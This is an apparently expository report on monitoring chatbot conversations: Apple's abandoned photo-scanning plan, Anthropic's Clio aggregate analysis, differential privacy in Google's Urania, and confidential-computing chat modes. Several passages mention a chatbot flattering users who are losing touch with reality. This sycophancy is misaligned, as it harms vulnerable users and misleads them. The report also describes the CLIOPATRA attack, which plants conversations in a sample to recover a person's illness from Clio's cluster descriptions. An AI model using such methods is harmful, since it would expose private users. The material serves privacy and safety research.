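In the call centre, the purpose of the monitoring mattered more than whether an algorithm or a person did it. With algorithmic monitoring, autonomy was 0.69 points higher when the calls were used only for feedback than when they were used for evaluation. That difference was about twice the gap between algorithmic and human monitoring when calls were used for evaluation. Tran's ChatGPT users cared little about purpose, but in those scenarios the purpose did not change what could happen to them.

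Raveendhran and Fast (2021) ran five experiments with 3,499 people and reached the opposite conclusion in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*. When 117 students chose how an app would track them during a test, 79 per cent preferred tracking by an algorithm to tracking by a person. In another experiment, 215 business students considered two jobs in which employees wore badges that tracked their social interactions. Their willingness to take the job averaged 3.54 out of 7 if an algorithm controlled the badge and 2.66 if an analyst did. They also worried less about other people's disapproval with the algorithm in control. A third experiment, with 1,101 employed adults, found the same preference even when the company would use the data for personnel decisions, though the gap was only about a third of a point.

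People still preferred no monitoring. In a fourth experiment, 82 per cent liked their imagined workplace when it had no monitoring, compared with 47 per cent when an algorithm monitored them and about 41 per cent when a person did.

Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people which arrangement they would accept, whereas most of Schlund and Zitek's experiments drew on surveillance that people had experienced. This may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it, because both teams also used imagined jobs. People may also fear both embarrassment, which software relieves, and misjudgement, which it may increase. The man who drinks might prefer software, while the novelist might prefer a person who can recognise fiction. Neither team measured what people were willing to disclose.

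In *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* (2025), van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden argue that loss of context is key to how workers respond to algorithmic surveillance. They base this on a three-wave survey of 435 Europeans who do paid tasks online. Schlund and Zitek ran their experiments before the release of ChatGPT, so people who now talk daily to software that follows a long conversation may trust it more to understand them than the participants did.

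### Apple's plan to scan photos

In August 2021 Apple announced a system that would have checked a great many private photos while letting people see almost none of them. It would have searched photos that users uploaded to iCloud, Apple's storage service, for known images of child sexual abuse. Apple (2021) described the steps in a security review:

1. The user's phone computes a perceptual hash of each photo before uploading it. This is a short code designed to stay the same when someone crops or resizes the picture.
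2. The phone compares the code with an encrypted list of codes for known abuse images. Apple includes a code only if child-safety organisations under at least two different governments have supplied it.
3. The phone attaches the result to the photo in an encrypted "safety voucher". At this stage, neither the phone nor Apple can tell whether the photo matched.
4. If an account exceeds a threshold, initially 30 matches, Apple can decrypt the vouchers of the matching photos, which contain low-resolution copies.
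5. A second hash checks the copies, and then human reviewers look at them. If they confirm the match, they close the account and report the user to a child-safety organisation that works with the police.

Apple stressed that there would be "no automated reporting". Software alone would handle users below the threshold, and Apple would not know how many matches each had.

To estimate the error rate, Apple compared 100 million ordinary photos with the list and found three false matches. It then assumed a much worse rate of one in a million, and set the threshold to keep the chance of wrongly flagging an account below one in a trillion. If false matches occur independently of each other, the calculation is:

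λ = number of photos × error rate

chance of 30 false matches = *e*^−λ × λ^30 / 30!

Here λ is the expected number of false matches. For a library of one million photos, λ is 1 and the chance is about 1.4 × 10^−33. The chance reaches one in a trillion at nearly six million photos.

The weak point is the assumption that false matches are independent of each other. Open Privacy objected that outsiders knew nothing about Apple's test photos and that the matching might not work equally well on every kind of image. If someone takes 40 nearly identical pictures and one falsely matches, many of the others may too.

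The human reviewers were there to catch such errors, and they also protected users against misuse of the list. If governments had pressed two organisations to add a photo of a protest to the list, Apple's reviewers would have seen that it did not show child abuse and would not have reported the people who had it. Without human reviewers, the match could have led straight to a report.

These safeguards did not satisfy critics. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that scanning on the device takes away users' control over who can access their data, and it delivered a petition with more than 60,000 signatures. Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, but did not explain why until August 2023, according to TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning* (2023).

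Apple gave its reasons for dropping the photo scan in a letter to a child-safety group, which Pitz reproduced in full in *Apple begründet Aus für automatischen Foto-Scan*. Apple wrote that scanning everyone's photos would give data thieves new openings, and that users could not be sure a tool for one kind of content would not later be used to search for political or religious material. It also noted that scanning on other platforms had caught innocent parents who had shared ordinary pictures of their babies. In 2021 Apple had presented its safeguards as protection against misuse and error. Its later reasons are close to Schneier's, since they mostly concern what people might do with the system after its launch.

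Apple has also faced lawsuits over child sexual abuse material on iCloud. A judge dismissed one on 14 July 2026, saying that protecting children was a matter for lawmakers (BNN Bloomberg, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*, 2026). State courts will hear West Virginia's lawsuit against Apple (Douglas, *Lawsuit Against Apple To Remain In State Court*, 2026).

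### What software misses on its own

Apple's software had an easier task than software that monitors conversations, because it only had to decide whether two pictures were the same, regardless of the owner's intentions. Matching chats against a list of known threats would not work, because people who threaten someone write new sentences, and a novelist may write the same sentences as fiction. At the error rate in the earlier worked example, software acting alone on ChatGPT's 900 million users would wrongly ban or report about 900,000 people.

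A language model can examine a whole conversation and may judge its meaning better than a tired reviewer who sees hundreds a day. Human readers are therefore useful more because they make different mistakes from the software than because they are more skilled. If nobody reads the flagged chats, the provider cannot tell how many of its flags are right. It can test the software on invented or donated conversations, but these may differ from what most users write.

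Appeals would reveal some of the errors. OpenAI says it may reconsider a decision if the user provides more information. If no human could read the conversation, a second program would have to decide the appeal, and it would probably make the same mistake if it resembled the first. The provider could instead let users ask for a human reader. This would help the novelist, but someone who lost an account over a shameful conversation would have to either let a person read it or accept the loss. The provider would then learn mainly about the errors that users were willing to show a human reader.

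Software can also miss harms that nobody designed it to find. Apple's system could not have recognised a newly taken photo of abuse, because no organisation would yet have supplied its code. Software trained to detect threats would likewise miss a chatbot that flatters a user who is losing touch with reality. Somebody has to notice such a fault before anyone can train software to look for it. Users' complaints and tools that group similar conversations may help, but a flattered user may see nothing to complain about.

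### Responses that need no reader

Automatic responses work best where a mistake does little harm. When Apple dropped its plan to scan iCloud photos, it turned to its Communication Safety feature, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos*. If a child receives or tries to send a nude picture, software on the device warns the child and offers help, and Apple learns nothing about it. If the software flags a harmless picture by mistake, the child sees an unnecessary warning before the picture. By August 2023 Apple had switched the feature on by default for all child accounts and extended it to video.

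A chatbot can similarly show a helpline number, refuse a request or end the chat. Whether software should act on a flag without a reader depends on how likely the flag is to be right (*p*) and on what is at stake. Acting does more good than harm if:

*p* × benefit of acting correctly > (1 − *p*) × harm of acting by mistake

Suppose showing a helpline number does 50 times as much good for someone who needs it as harm to someone who doesn't. Showing it is worthwhile if more than about 2 per cent of flags are right. If a mistaken police visit does as much harm as a justified one does good, more than half of flags must be right for sending police to be worthwhile. In the worked example, 35 per cent of flags were right at first, which would be enough for the helpline but not for the police.

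Even showing a helpline number can do harm that is hard to measure, because it reveals to the user that software has detected something. The new mother with unwanted thoughts might call the number, or she might take it as a warning and stop writing. Ending the chat is riskier, especially for people who have no one else to talk to.

None of these responses can protect a third person who is already in danger. If the divorced man threatens his former wife, software can end the chat, but it can't warn her without alerting a person.

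## Clio: finding patterns of use without reading conversations

Fully automated software mostly finds the harms it was designed to find. Aggregate analysis can help analysts notice others by showing them patterns across many conversations but not the individual texts. The best-documented system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic introduced in December 2024 and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to follow one conversation through every stage.

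### From a bottle of wine to a cluster

Suppose the divorced man writes to Claude: "I've drunk a bottle of wine a night since Karen left in March. I teach at Millbrook Primary and nobody there knows. Is it dangerous to just stop?" Some days later, Clio includes his conversation in a random sample.

Clio first extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its length, its language or what the user wanted. A simple program counts the messages. For most other facets, a small version of Claude answers a fixed question about the conversation in at most two sentences. Its instructions are to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including the names of people and places. The man's request might become "to explain whether it is safe to stop drinking suddenly after months of heavy use", which leaves out Karen and the school. The summary might still mention that he teaches,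 since "teacher" is not a proper noun.

A second model turns this summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that work like coordinates on a map. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby coordinates, so the summary of the man's question is close to one about giving up beer, even if the two share hardly any words.

Clio then groups nearby positions into clusters using a method called k-means. It places a chosen number of centres (*k*) on the map, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its conversations, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. For a large sample, *k* can be many thousands. Anthropic keeps the exact figures secret because spammers could use them to work out how much they could send without forming their own cluster.

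A larger version of Claude names each cluster. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, so that the name fits the cluster and distinguishes it from nearby ones. It might name the man's cluster "Advise on cutting down or stopping heavy drinking".

Clio applies two further safeguards before an analyst sees anything. It drops any cluster with too few conversations or too few accounts, counting accounts separately because one person could have fifty conversations about wine. Claude also rates each cluster's description from 1 to 5, where 1 means the description could identify an individual, 2 a specific organisation or community, and 3 a group of a few thousand people. Clio removes clusters that score below 3, so a description that mentioned teachers at Millbrook Primary should be removed.

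Finally, Claude arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, for example by grouping 1,000 narrow clusters under 100 broader headings, and those under 10 broader still. An analyst can open a heading about health, find the cluster on heavy drinking, and see how large it is and which languages its users write in, but she can't open the man's conversation. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each.

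### How well it sorts and what it lets through

To test Clio's sorting, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94 per cent of them to the right topic, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. Accuracy ranged from 92.7 per cent in Georgian to 95.4 per cent in English. On a second set of conversations, which covered 18 harmful or unethical topics, accuracy fell to 84 per cent. The researchers attributed part of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects, which also made the test conversations worse.

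These figures slightly overstate Clio's performance. The researchers gave it the list of correct topics and asked it to match its clusters to them, so the test does not measure how often it would discover a topic that nobody had listed. The test conversations, which Claude wrote, may also be tidier than real ones. In a separate check, staff read 200 real conversations and found 96 per cent of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left some out. If the man had spent an hour on lesson plans before he mentioned the wine, Clio might have classified the conversation as teaching.

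To test privacy, the researchers ran the automated auditor on data from 5,000 real conversations. It found private information in about 10 per cent of the original texts, 1.5 per cent of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor had been right on 98 per cent of 1,237 test examples. But 5,000 conversations make few clusters. If there were 50, finding no private information in their descriptions would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 6 per cent. The result also depends on what the auditor counts as private, and later tests by outsiders called that into question.

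### What Anthropic's safety staff found with it

Clio is good at detecting misuse spread over many accounts. In September 2024 it found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords on a single topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were automated and belonged to one spam network, which Anthropic removed. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get sexually explicit role play. Clio also exposed people reselling access to Claude.

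Anthropic also uses Clio when it doesn't know what to expect. In October 2024 it released a version of Claude that could operate a computer desktop, and staff looked through clusters of those sessions for harms that their tests had missed. Before that year's American elections, Anthropic used Claude to pick out conversations about US politics and Clio to group them. Most were harmless, such as explanations of how the political system works. Most of the activity that Anthropic removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid.

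The third use is to check other safety software. Claude rated a sample of 500,000 conversations for how worrying they were, and Tamkin and colleagues compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that Anthropic's classifiers had flagged. The two mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), but the classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their own CVs, programmers with questions about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' fighting strength. They had often missed sexually explicit text when the user asked for a translation. In a cluster of unrestricted role play on sensitive themes, they flagged only 31 per cent of conversations.

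This helps with a problem that automated-only review leaves unsolved, since it reveals kinds of mistakes without anyone having to read every flagged chat. Claude's ratings can also be wrong, though. They agreed well with human ratings on 200 conversations, but comparing Claude's ratings with the classifiers' won't reveal a mistake they both make.

### When staff can trace a cluster to an account

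Clio in effect has two versions, one for research and one for safety. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, employees have no access to the original conversations in the research version. In the safety version, a small number of authorised staff can link the results to individual accounts. Tamkin and colleagues add that safety runs also omit the minimum cluster sizes and the privacy audit, because those would hide the people the staff are looking for.

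According to Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the post that announced the system, safety staff review clusters for likely breaches of the rules, such as one named "incite hateful behavior". If they suspect a breach, they may identify the accounts behind the cluster, read conversations by hand and take action. Anthropic does not ban anyone automatically based on a cluster.

The man's question about wine breaks no rule, so a safety analyst would have no reason to look him up. If he asked how to get into his former wife's email, Clio might put his conversation in a cluster about breaking into other people's accounts, and staff might then read it. They might also read the conversation of a woman in the same cluster who had only forgotten her own password. For these users, Clio comes before human review rather than replacing it.

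The two versions are also connected, because Anthropic routinely passes aggregated results to its safety team when a research run turns up a forbidden activity. The results contain no names, but the team learns from them what to look for.

### What a cluster cannot show

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If the divorced man describes waiting outside an office with a knife, the research version will either drop his conversation or put it in a large cluster about divorce, named for what most users in that cluster want. Finding him requires software that checks each conversation separately.

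Clio can also miss small groups. Suppose 500 people each have one conversation about stalking a former partner, and Clio samples one conversation in a hundred. The sample will include about five of them. If a cluster needs at least 50 accounts, roughly 5,000 people would have to have such a conversation before one could be expected to appear. Anthropic sometimes merges clusters that are too small, so the five might appear under "relationship problems". It also plans to raise its minimums substantially to protect privacy, which would hide even larger groups. Whatever the minimum, Clio can't summarise subjects that people decide not to mention.

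Overseers also can't tell from a cluster whether anything bad has happened. In spring 2026 Anthropic let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, each design a study of roughly 250,000 conversations. The groups saw only aggregated results. The Stanford group found that people gave Claude consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of the conversations it studied, a larger share than earlier research had suggested.

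But the answers depend heavily on how researchers word a question, and errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. The outside groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chats that they could read. Some questions that worked there produced misleading categories when applied to Claude conversations, which are less casual. Anthropic withheld one set of Oxford's results because it suspected a badly phrased question had spoiled them.

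Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns researchers not to use Clio's clusters named for harmful behaviour to estimate how common a harm is. Clio's instructions favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to find a fault when asked for one, so a reply that merely agrees with the user can end up in a cluster about "uncritical sycophancy". If an overseer suspects that Claude flatters people who are losing touch with reality, Clio could show that such conversations may exist, but somebody would probably still have to read a few to find out whether they do.

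### Differential privacy

Clio's privacy depends on how well Claude follows instructions, which nobody can prove in advance. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and others defined in 2006, is a mathematical limit on how much any one record can affect what an analysis publishes. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, apply it to chatbot conversations. Imagine running the same analysis twice, once with the man's conversation and once without it. For every possible result:

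chance of the result with it ≤ *e*^ε × chance of the result without it + δ

The same must hold when "with" and "without" are swapped. A smaller epsilon (ε) gives stronger protection. At ε = 0, neither the man's conversation nor anyone else's would affect the results, so the results would be useless. Delta (δ) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Suppose a colleague thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the man's conversation is in the data. If δ is negligible, the published results can multiply the odds by at most *e*^ε. With ε = 1, the colleague's estimate can rise to just under 3 per cent. With ε = 5 it can reach 60 per cent, and with ε = 17 it can come close to 100 per cent. These are worst cases, and a real snoop would usually learn far less.

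Urania, a system from Google, starts with summaries and embeddings, as Clio does. It then adds random noise when choosing the cluster centres and when counting the conversations in each cluster, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low. It samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each one from a fixed list of about 200. Urania counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent. Another model writes the cluster's description from those keywords alone, so it cannot repeat details from the summaries even if it ignores its instructions.

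Liu and colleagues tested this on a public collection of about a million chats. They measured what share of the topics in a simplified Clio's descriptions also appeared in Urania's. Each total for ε below is the sum of the amounts the researchers allowed for each noisy step.

| Setting | Total ε | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
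| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

Between the weakest and the strictest setting, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. Even at the strictest setting, ε would allow the colleague's suspicion to rise from 1 to 60 per cent. Between the first two noisy settings, coverage fell by 36 per cent while the number of descriptions fell by only 11 per cent. Liu and colleagues suspect that some kinds of conversation drop out systematically, but they could not tell which. Noise generally damages small groups most, so rare dangers are likely to be among the first to disappear from the results.

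Urania's descriptions are also vaguer. For a user who asked whether the assistant spoke Russian, the copy of Clio produced "Russian Language Support and Communication", while Urania produced "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology". A language model judge still chose Urania's descriptions in 62 to 70 per cent of comparisons, perhaps because broad labels seldom sound wrong. When it scored each description on its own, both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5.

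The guarantee covers each conversation separately. If the man has written about his drinking in ten conversations, the limit for all ten together is *e*^10ε, which is practically no limit. The guarantee also covers only what the analysts release. The provider still holds the original conversations, and a court can demand them unless something like hardware protection prevents the provider from accessing them too.

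Google has since used Urania on real data. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests for AI-generated and edited images, which often show the users or their families. *SHIP* (2026) compares five approaches that give a strict guarantee, including Urania, and leaves out most others because they cannot give one.

### Tests for leaks

Liu and colleagues tested how much a description reveals in practice. They ran both systems 200 times on about 100 invented conversations, including one sensitive conversation about health in half of the runs. They then used a simple detector to try to identify those runs from the descriptions. It scored 0.58 for the copy of Clio and 0.53 for Urania, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With so few runs, that gap could easily be due to chance, and the detector was too crude to show that either system was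 safe.

A badly designed system can leak private details through its cluster summaries. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) planted made-up email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in 3,000 invented conversations. When the summaries quoted examples from users, planted strings appeared in the summaries of 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any. With a minimum of 25 conversations per cluster and a filter for such strings, none appeared, but 41 per cent fewer clusters were published. The filter was designed to match the planted strings, and real secrets would be harder to catch. Clio's summaries are not meant to quote users.

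*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) is the most serious test. It used a local copy of Clio to test whether an outsider who could plant conversations in the data could learn a particular person's illness from the published descriptions. The targets were 100 invented medical chats mixed with about 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker knew the target's age, sex and one symptom. Guessing from those facts alone was right for 22 per cent of targets. With the descriptions, the figure was 39 per cent when Claude models ran the copy, and 81 per cent with the Chinese model Qwen.

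Larger samples gave more protection. In a version where the attacker knew five symptoms and guessed only when confident, the attack revealed the illness of 26 per cent of targets in a sample of 1,000 chats, 8 per cent in 10,000 and 2 per cent in 100,000. With Claude models, all of those guesses were right.

Clio's layers of protection failed together. The first summaries are supposed to omit private details, but they named the illness in 49 per cent of the test chats. Across all the models tested, the auditor flagged none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness, and it gave more than half of them the top score for privacy. Its stated reasons were that the descriptions contained no names and that age, sex and illness are general facts. But even without a name, a description of a divorced teacher in his forties who drinks a bottle of wine a night might let his colleagues recognise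 him.

Annamalai and colleagues also attacked a version of Urania. With Claude models, the share of confident guesses that were right fell from 100 per cent to 65 per cent at ε = 50 and to 48 per cent at ε = 25. The noise gave more protection than the auditor even at these very weak privacy settings.

Anthropic acknowledged the risk when the researchers reported it, but considers such an attack impractical. It publishes the dates of a sample only after the study, so an attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing when the sample would be taken or what Anthropic would ask. Staff also check every cluster before release. A team at Imperial College London with $1,000 of Claude credits spent two weeks trying and failing to identify people in the data from the 2026 studies. At most, it linked one cluster to a popular open-source software project.

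The Imperial team worked from published data, so its result does not contradict the attack, which relied on planted conversations. Annamalai and colleagues object that outside researchers, or people they know, may learn a study's design in advance, and that malicious groups already send chatbots huge numbers of messages. At present the divorced man has little to fear, because an attacker would have to know a good deal about him, plant conversations in the right weeks and be lucky enough that the sample included his own conversation. Still, the attack weakens the argument that several imperfect safeguards are safe together, because the same kind of detail got past all of them.

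### Fixed labels instead of free descriptions

OpenAI used a more rigid method for its 2025 study of how people use ChatGPT. As Annamalai and colleagues describe it, software first removed personal details. Five classifiers then labeled each message from predefined lists, the longest with 333 entries, and OpenAI published only results that combined data from at least 100 users. A label such as "health" is much less likely than a sentence to include a stray personal detail, though a rare combination of labels might still identify someone.

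*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), a study of WildChat, gives an example of such a classifier. It labels a message 1 if the message is probably part of somebody's work and 0 otherwise. "Rewrite this HR complaint" counts as work, and "does ice reduce pimples?" does not. Fixed labels are good for measuring how common something is, which Clio's shifting clusters do badly. But fixed labels can't reveal uses that nobody thought to list, which Clio was built to find.

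Even when no person reads the conversations, a study may not be anonymous. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) used software to classify the emotional content of conversations by heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, without anyone reading them. The researchers then used an account identifier to link each user's results to their survey answers about themselves.

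### Whether users speak more freely

No published study seems to have tested whether people tell a chatbot more when they know that analysts will see only aggregates. Tamkin and colleagues warn that some users may instead find Clio invasive and lose trust. They respond by being open about the system, but they did not measure the effect of that openness. Mehta suggests, also without data, that publishing narrow clusters on stigmatised subjects could deter people from asking for help.

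The effect may be small. The ChatGPT users Tran and colleagues surveyed hardly cared whether shared conversations were anonymous. Aggregate analysis is also harder to explain than deletion, and many people in Kwesi's study doubted that privacy controls would work as promised. But users who mainly worry about a stranger's opinion might be relieved to hear that a stranger will see only the name of a group.

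The trial of notices proposed earlier could also include this one: "Software will group this conversation with many others, and analysts will see only a description of the group." The provider would have to keep safety reviewers and contractors away from those conversations to make the notice true. Anthropic could not honestly show it to ordinary users today, because it employs people to read some chats and its safety staff can trace a cluster to an account.

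Clio could help score such a trial. For each conversation, Claude would answer a multiple-choice question such as "Does the user describe a health problem of their own?", and the researchers would compare the totals for each notice without reading the conversations. The totals would still be wrong if a man asked about his own drinking but said it was a friend's.

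## Confidential computing: when the provider cannot read the conversation

Clio limits what Anthropic's analysts see, but Anthropic still holds the conversations. Confidential computing goes further by processing data inside hardware designed to stop even the machine's operator from reading it.

WhatsApp, which Meta owns, already hides messages between two people from the company. The sender's phone encrypts them, and only the recipient's phone can decrypt them. A chatbot can't work the same way, because the model is too large to run on a phone and needs the decrypted question to produce an answer. Confidential computing therefore decrypts messages inside a sealed compartment of the company's server. On 13 May 2026, Meta announced Incognito Chat, which uses this method for conversations with its chatbot, Meta AI. *The Day the Provider Stopped Reading Your Chats* (Christakis and Swire, 2026)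 describes it as the first real deployment of a chatbot mode in which hardware, and not just policy, limits what the provider can read.

### How a question reaches the model

Suppose the divorced man opens an Incognito Chat and asks whether it is dangerous to stop drinking suddenly. Meta's technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, last updated October 2026) explains how the system handles such a request.

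The model runs in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a protected part of a server. AMD's processor encrypts the enclave's memory with keys it never gives to the rest of the machine. NVIDIA graphics chips with their own protections do the model's heavy calculations. Meta's administrators can shut an enclave down but cannot log in to it.

The man's phone first obtains an anonymous credential, which proves that the request comes from a genuine WhatsApp user without revealing which one. It then contacts Meta through a relay run by another company, Fastly. The relay can see the phone's internet address but can't read the request, while Meta receives the encrypted request without the address. Meta's system therefore has to choose an enclave without information about who is asking. An attacker who had broken into one enclave out of a thousand could not steer this man to it, and would have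 about a one in a thousand chance of getting the man's session.

Before the phone sends the question, it checks what software the enclave is running. This is remote attestation. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. The enclave also creates a fresh pair of encryption keys, and the phone supplies a random number. In simplified form, the processor then produces:

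report = chip's signature on (software fingerprint, enclave's public key, phone's random number)

The signature shows that the report comes from a genuine AMD chip. The public key ties the report to this connection, so an impostor cannot pass off another machine's report as its own. The random number shows that the report is new.

A fingerprint is of little use unless someone knows what the software it identifies does, so Meta has committed to giving the programs to eligible researchers, who can look for code that copies messages out of the enclave. Meta also submits each version's fingerprint to a log kept by Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, where entries can be added but not removed. The phone sends nothing unless Cloudflare has signed the fingerprint. Meta could still publish a version that leaks messages, but its fingerprint would stay in the log.

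Only then does the phone encrypt the man's question so that the chosen enclave alone can read it. The model writes an answer, the enclave encrypts it for the phone, and the system keeps neither the question nor the answer. If he asks a follow-up, his phone has to resend the earlier conversation.

### What the user still has to trust

The man no longer has to trust every Meta employee with access to a server, but he still depends on several companies and people:

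- AMD and NVIDIA, which make the chips and vouch for them. Meta's security analysis assumes that they will not conspire with an attacker.
- Meta's own app, which has his question in plain text before encrypting it and carries out the checks on the enclave.
- Fastly, which could help Meta work out whose request is whose. The security firm NCC Group pointed to this risk after its staff put a combined 115 person-days of work into a review, according to Christakis and Swire.
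- The researchers who examine the software, since he almost certainly can't do so himself.

He also has to trust that the engineers made no serious mistakes. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the system before launch and described the results in *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). It found 28 problems, eight of them severe. Some would have let an insider at Meta change how the enclave behaved while its fingerprint still looked right. Meta fixed 16 of the problems fully and four partly, and explained why it left the other eight, which were minor. Trail of Bits concluded that the flaws lay in how Meta had built the system, not in the basic idea, and expects other companies to make similar mistakes.

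Some text leaves the enclave even when the system works as designed. If the model needs recent information, it sends Meta a plain-text search query of up to 100 characters, at most five times per message. Meta does not link the query to the user's identity. A query about stopping alcohol suddenly would reveal very little about the user, but one about the staff alcohol policy at Millbrook Primary might point to a particular teacher. Users can see the queries and turn search off.

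Researchers have also broken confidential computing protections when they had physical access to the machine. Trail of Bits notes that AMD's design does not fully protect against advanced physical attacks. AMD also leaves its customers to defend against many side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from clues such as patterns of memory use. Meta responds by guarding its data centres, restricting which processors users' phones will accept, and making it hard to target a chosen person. These measures would protect users less if Meta itself were the attacker, whether by choice or under a government order, because it controls the buildings. Random routing would still make it hard to single out one user, but Meta could read many people's chats if it compromised enough of its machines.

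ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, is similarly cautious. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) gives guidelines for companies that use the technology and describes the risks that remain for users even when companies follow them.

### Apple, Google and Confer

Apple introduced a system with the same basic structure two years before Incognito Chat. *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that handle requests too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac. The device encrypts each request for a small set of servers whose software appears in a public log. The servers delete the data after replying and lack the remote login tools administrators normally use. Apple photographs each server's components at high resolution before sealing it, and an outside observer monitors the checks made when it reaches the data centre.

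Google's system is newer and gives outsiders less to check. According to *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), Google publishes fingerprints of its server programs, and an outside auditor has reviewed the design. When the system launched in November 2025, experts could not yet inspect the evidence exchanged between a phone and a server, though Google planned to allow this. Without that evidence, outsiders can read the list of approved programs, but it is harder for them to confirm that a server is running one of them.

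| System | What the company should be unable to read | What it still receives | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple, Private Cloud Compute | Requests and replies | A fixed set of operating measurements | Every production program, some source code, and a version that runs on a Mac |
| WhatsApp, Private Processing | Requests, replies and the results of safety checks | Approved log entries, operating measurements and web searches | Programs, but not models or the standing instructions given to them |
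| Google, Private AI Compute | Requests and replies | Anonymous statistics | Fingerprints of programs and a summary of the audit |

Apple gives itself up to 90 days to publish a program after logging it. Meta may also delay some releases by about 90 days when they contain security fixes that other companies haven't announced yet. A bad version could therefore run for weeks before anyone outside the company could examine it.

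In 2026 Apple began running some requests on Google's servers, according to its *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*. Users whose requests run there depend on Google, Intel and NVIDIA as well as Apple. To compensate, Apple keeps a ledger of every machine used, and it requires proof from at least two independent manufacturers wherever a compromised component could leak data. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over a summer preview, so the earliest users had fewer of them.

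Confer is a chatbot from Moxie Marlinspike, who founded the encrypted messaging app Signal. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot*, the user's device creates and stores the encryption key, and people with the right skills can check which code is running. Confer is open source, so they can read its source code, which is much easier than analysing the compiled programs that Meta releases.

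Apple's system supports assistant features on its devices. Google's was first used for suggestions and summaries of recordings on Pixel phones, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device-level privacy*. Incognito Chat and Confer are for open-ended conversations like those people have with ChatGPT. Anthropic has at least studied the approach, publishing a paper with the security company Pattern Labs on its design and security risks, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025). But providers can still read ordinary conversations with ChatGPT and Claude.

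### What an overseer loses

OpenAI reports a flagged conversation to police only after staff have read it. If the divorced man used an Incognito Chat to describe waiting outside his former wife's office with a knife, no reviewer at Meta could read it. Christakis and Swire expect providers to make fewer referrals as a result.

Meta would also find it hard to investigate the account. Clio exposed a spam network by comparing many accounts, but an enclave that keeps no record of past conversations cannot make that comparison. Christakis and Swire note that software inside an enclave can temporarily block someone who keeps trying to get around the safety rules. But if the enclave has only the data the phone sends it, a user may be able to escape notice by starting a new chat.

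The provider would have no conversation to give investigators afterwards. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, OpenAI could say what its software had flagged and when it had closed the account. Families who sued the company in California in April 2026 rely on what it knew. With an Incognito Chat, Meta would have a record only that somebody made a request. Families in a similar case could still argue that Meta should have known its product was dangerous, but they would have to base their case on how it designed and tested its safeguards.

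Christakis and Swire point out that this gives providers a questionable incentive. The more closely a company monitors conversations, the more evidence it creates for people who want to sue it, so sealing the conversations protects the company as well as the user. If the man's former wife wanted his chats for a custody case, for example, her lawyer could not get them from Meta. But the man could not recover them either if he needed to show that the chatbot had given him dangerous advice.

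Discovering new harms would be harder still. Meta's model writes half of an Incognito Chat, whereas two people in a sealed conversation write everything themselves. The company cannot see whether its model is flattering someone who is losing touch with reality. Meta also cannot use the conversations to train better models. Christakis and Swire guess that it will rely instead on public, licensed and artificial data, and on conversations that users choose to report.

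Meta can still study the chats it can read, but these may become less representative. Suppose 1,000 people a day write to Meta AI about suicidal thoughts, and 700 of them move to Incognito Chat. The 300 who remain may be less worried about privacy, less aware of the option or in more of a hurry. If the model makes a mistake mainly with people who are ashamed and secretive, reviewers could study all 300 conversations and rarely see the mistake.

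### Safety checks inside the enclave

A provider can run safety software inside the enclave, as Meta does, so that the software can read the conversation. Christakis and Swire name Llama Guard 2, a classifier that checks messages and replies for harmful content. If it finds a request for help with a bomb, the enclave can return a refusal without Meta learning about it. If a user mentions suicide, the model can suggest sources of help. Meta also hides how much data passes between the enclave and its classifiers, because someone might infer the result from the amount.

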